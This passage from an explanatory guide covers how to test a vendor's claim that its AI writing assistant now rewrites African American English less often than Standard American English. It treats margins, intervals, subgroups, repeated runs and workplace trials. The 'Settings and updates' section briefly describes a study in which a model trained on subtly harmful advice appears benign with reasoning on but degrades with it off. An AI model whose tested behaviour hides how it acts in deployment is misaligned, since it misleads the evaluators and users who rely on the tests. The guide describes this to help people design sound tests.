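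With a margin of two points, the verdict on the same data would be "insufficient information". A vendor free to choose the margin after seeing the data would naturally choose three.

### The change from version 4

The result for version 5 alone can't show the improvement the vendor also claims, because version 4 may have had the same one-point gap. The evaluator therefore runs version 4 on the same pairs and finds that it rewrote 30 per cent of the AAE sentences and 12 per cent of the SAE sentences. That is a gap of 18 points, so the gap has shrunk by 17 points.

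To calculate an interval for that change, the evaluator scores each pair under each version: 1 if the assistant rewrote only the AAE sentence, -1 if it rewrote only the SAE sentence, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap. The evaluator then subtracts each pair's version 5 score from its version 4 score. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.55, their average has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from 14.8 to 19.2 points.

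*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question in this way. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so this usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference. The evaluator needs a working copy of version 4. If the vendor has switched it off, the evaluator can show that the gap is small now but not that it has shrunk.

As with the pay gaps in Liu and colleagues' experiment, finding a statistically significant gap in the old version and a non-significant one in the new version would not prove an improvement. If each gap has a margin of error of 3.5 points, a gap of 4 points is significant and a gap of 3 is not, but the 1-point difference could easily be chance.

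### A gap that closes for the wrong reason

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making a system worse for the better-served group to achieve equality. The table shows version 4 and four possible successors. The last two columns show how often each version missed a genuine typing error such as "teh".

| Version | AAE rewritten | SAE rewritten | Gap | Typos missed in AAE | Typos missed in SAE |
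|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 12% | 18 points | 10% | 10% |
| 5a | 12.5% | 11.5% | 1 point | 10% | 10% |
| 5b | 31% | 30% | 1 point | 10% | 10% |
| 5c | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 60% | 60% |
| 5d | 12.5% | 11.5% | 1 point | 25% | 10% |

All four successors have the same gap in rewriting, but only 5a is a real repair. Version 5b rewrites AAE sentences as often as before and has become much worse for people who write in SAE. Version 5c has nearly stopped rewriting because it has nearly stopped correcting anything. Version 5d leaves AAE grammar alone but seems to mistake typing errors in AAE sentences for dialect, so Keisha's self-assessment would go to her manager with more typing errors.

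The evaluator can rule out the last three by setting additional conditions before the test. For example, the rewriting rate for AAE must fall by at least ten points, the rewriting rate for SAE and the share of missed errors in each dialect must not rise by more than two points, and the gap in missed errors must pass its own equivalence test.

Attempts to reduce bias have had mixed effects on different errors. In one experiment in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025), debiasing techniques slightly improved accuracy but had little or no effect on the gap in false positives between dialects. In another, the same techniques narrowed the differences between dialects.

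A report that gives only one measure can also miss a gap that another would show. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), a study by researchers at Superhuman, the company behind the writing aid Grammarly, compared AI-text detectors across 41 groups of writing, including essays by disabled students and tweets in AAE. One detector's precision (the share of its positive answers that were right) was 0.98 for students with and without disabilities. Its recall (the share of texts it should have marked positive that it did) was 0.19 for disabled students and 0.37 for the others. The paper doesn't make clear whether a positive answer means human or AI writing, so it is hard to tell which mistake disabled students faced more often.

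### Combined groups

An average can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose that 240 of the 2,400 pairs contain misspellings typical of dyslexic writers. If the gap is ten points for those pairs and zero for the rest, the overall gap is one point and version 5 passes, even though it often rewrites text by dyslexic AAE speakers.

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested 16 AI-text detectors on 41,743 essays by US students, all written by people. Race and gender seemed to make little difference when considered separately. The researchers then divided the students into 16 groups by gender, race, economic disadvantage and whether they were learning English. Seven detectors were significantly more likely to flag essays by non-White English learners as AI-generated, but only one was significantly more likely to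 flag those by White English learners.

Part of that contrast may come from the number of essays, since 9,443 were by non-White English learners and only 1,221 by White ones, which made a difference of the same size harder to detect for White students. The researchers also compared each group with all the other essays. Comparing the two groups of English learners directly would have shown more clearly whether race mattered among them. Their results are still a good reason to test combinations, because the separate analyses of race and gender had suggested little bias.

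Each combination needs enough material of its own. Stowe and colleagues had only 208 essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students and warn that this was too few to detect a bias. If the vendor wants to claim a gap below three points for dyslexic AAE speakers, the evaluator needs at least 1,200 pairs for them alone, assuming d is again 10 per cent.

### Many comparisons

Testing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 per cent. Stowe and colleagues guarded against this by dividing their threshold of 0.01 by the number of comparisons. They tested 16 detectors on four characteristics, so a p-value had to be below about 0.00016. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can apply less strict corrections to all of a tester's comparisons,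 including those the tester might prefer not to report.

When a vendor claims equality, whether it needs to correct for testing many groups depends on the exact claim. If it claims that the gap is below three points for every group, and every group has to pass, it needs no correction because each added group only makes the claim harder to support. But if it tests 20 groups and advertises only the ones that passed, it needs a correction because some of them may have passed by luck.

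A regulator that wants to penalise a vendor must instead show that the gap is larger than the margin. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) offer a stricter test for this purpose and more sensitive tests for early screening, where missing a real problem is worse than raising a false alarm. A vendor that escapes a penalty under the stricter test has not shown that its tool treats people equally, because the gap may exceed the margin even if the regulator can't prove it.

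### Repeated runs and related sentences

Because outputs vary between runs, the evaluator should submit each sentence several times and average the results. In an example by Miller, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and further repetition can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The evaluator therefore should not count five runs of 2,400 pairs as 12,000 independent results.

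Kondapally and colleagues had models rate each tweet five times and used the majority vote as the final rating. Using a majority vote here would be a mistake because it could hide a bias. If the assistant rewrites an AAE sentence in two runs out of five and never rewrites the SAE version, a majority vote would count both as unchanged, even though the person who wrote the AAE sentence would face a 40 per cent chance of an unwanted change.

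The evaluator should also use the settings that customers get, rather than turning off the model's "creativity", as Axon did. Miller advises against reducing a model's randomness just to get steadier results, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can even make the estimate less precise.

Sentences by the same person tend to resemble one another, so eight pairs from one writer provide less information than one pair from each of eight writers. Suppose 300 people wrote eight pairs each. If results for pairs by the same writer correlate at 0.1, the interval for version 5 becomes 1.3 times as wide, and version 5 still passes. If they correlate at 0.5, the interval becomes 2.1 times as wide and runs from about -1.3 to 3.3, so the verdict becomes insufficient information. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one real reading test.

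The evaluator can also check the test on cases with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then makes deliberate changes to see whether the test detects them. Here the evaluator could compare version 5 with itself, then use software to alter a further 5 per cent of the AAE outputs, which should raise the measured gap by roughly five points.

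### Unlabelled dialect and other tasks

The test sentences should not have labels such as "written in AAE", because the vendor may have fixed only the response to the label and not the covert bias that Hofmann and colleagues measured. The test should also include documents that mix dialects, such as meeting notes that quote both Keisha and Claire, because Kondapally and colleagues found that a fix that works on separate texts may not work when a model compares them.

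A pass on the spelling check is weak evidence about the assistant's other features. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that disadvantages for some dialects arise at every stage of building a language model, and that single remedies reduce particular measured gaps without removing the underlying gap. To claim that its summaries also treat AAE and SAE alike, the vendor needs a separate test that measures, for example, how often a summary changes the writer's meaning.

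### Settings and updates

A result applies only to the configuration the evaluator tested. Kaplan took a small model that reasons before it answers and trained it on medical advice, increasing the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training material was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The experiment did not involve dialect, but reasoning might hide a dialect bias in a similar way. If the vendor tests version 5 with reasoning on but sells it with reasoning off to save money, the result may not apply to what customers use.

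Another reason to retest is that the underlying model can change without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The failure could have been random, and the study was small, but a vendor can't tell a random failure from a real change without repeating its tests.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests, including bias tests, whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Rerunning the same tests is a good way to catch old faults that return, but a new claim of improvement needs to be tested on new pairs.

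### What happens to the people who use it

If version 5 passes all these checks, Keisha's employer knows that it makes fewer unwanted changes to AAE. To find out how this affects employees, the employer could randomly assign half of them to version 5 and leave the others on version 4. If colleagues edit each other's documents, everyone in an office should get the same version. An employer that eventually wants everyone on version 5 can switch offices in random order over several months and compare those that have switched with those still waiting.

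The researcher should keep each original text, the assistant's suggestions, a record of which ones the writer accepted, and the final text. Suppose version 4 suggests unwanted changes to 30 of every 100 AAE sentences and writers accept 40 per cent of them, which leaves 12 in the final text. Version 5 suggests unwanted changes to only 12.5 of every 100, but these are harder to notice and writers accept 80 per cent of them, which leaves 10. Unwanted suggestions have fallen by 58 per cent, but unwanted changes in the final text by only 17 per cent.

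Readers who don't know who wrote each text, or which version of the assistant the writer used, can then rate the finished documents. Some readers may look down on AAE, so leaving Keisha's dialect alone could lower her ratings. In that case, the assistant would treat her more fairly as a user, but her results at work would be worse. The researcher should report both findings and ask Keisha whether the text expresses what she meant. The vendor could still claim that it had reduced unwanted rewriting, but not that it had improved anyone's performance reviews.

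Promotions matter more to Keisha than readers' ratings, but few employers are large enough to study them. Suppose about 15 per cent of employees win a promotion each year, and a researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point change in the promotion gap between AAE and SAE writers. The researcher would need about 1,600 people in each of four groups (AAE and SAE writers using each version), or 6,400 in total. The trial would need more people if whole offices switched versions together. Accepted suggestions and readers' ratings are more practical measures for most trials.

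The researcher also has to know who writes in AAE and, for combined groups, who is disabled. Employees can report this themselves to an outside researcher who doesn't show individual answers to the employer, so that the trial doesn't depend on proxies such as names or writing style. They must not lose anything by refusing. The researcher needs legal advice before asking, because some countries restrict collecting data on race and health. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the results should include how many refused.

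### The cost, and what a small vendor could do

The main expense of the dataset test is writing and checking the sentence pairs. If each pair takes seven minutes and the work costs $40 an hour, 2,400 pairs cost about $11,000, which a large vendor can afford. The trial at work would cost much more because it needs months of cooperation from an employer.

A small vendor could begin with 430 pairs, which would cost about $2,000 at the same rates and be enough for a margin of five points if d is 10 per cent. It could not claim that the gap is below three points, but it could publish the interval and let buyers judge. It could also limit its claim to a single task, such as the spelling check. *evalci* can calculate intervals that allow for related sentences, but its sample-size function is for detecting a gap, so the vendor would still need the formula for equivalence.

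Several small vendors could also pay a university to build one set of pairs and keep it secret from all of them. A vendor that sells to schools and can't collect pupils' race could compare outcomes between schools using published figures on each school's racial mix. This is much weaker than a randomised trial because the schools differ in other ways, but it could reveal a problem that deserves a proper test.

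### Common claims and the evidence they need

The table applies the same standards to statements that buyers of writing aids may hear from vendors.

| Vendor's statement | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| "We tested for bias and found none." | The version, task and groups tested, and an interval for each gap that lies entirely within a margin set before the test |
| "We have reduced bias by 90 per cent." | Results for the old and new versions on the same held-out set, with each group's error rates and an interval for the change in the gap |
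| "Our accuracy is the same for every group." | False positive and false negative rates for each group, with an equivalence test for each |
| "The tool can't be biased because it never sees names." | How often the masking misses names from each group, and tests with the clues that remain, such as pronouns and dialect |
| "We use a model that has passed bias tests." | Tests of the finished product, with the prompts, filters and settings that customers get |
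| "The tool works equally well for all users." | Results for each group and for combined groups, including disabled people and speakers of other dialects, with enough material for each |
| "Independent experts have audited our tool." | Who chose the tests, what access the experts had, whether the vendor could block or edit the report, and the full results |
| "We monitor the tool continuously for bias." | A list of the tests and of the changes that trigger them, with dated results for every version |
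| "Our tool makes performance reviews fairer." | A randomised trial or staged rollout that compares ratings or decisions between groups, with and without the tool |
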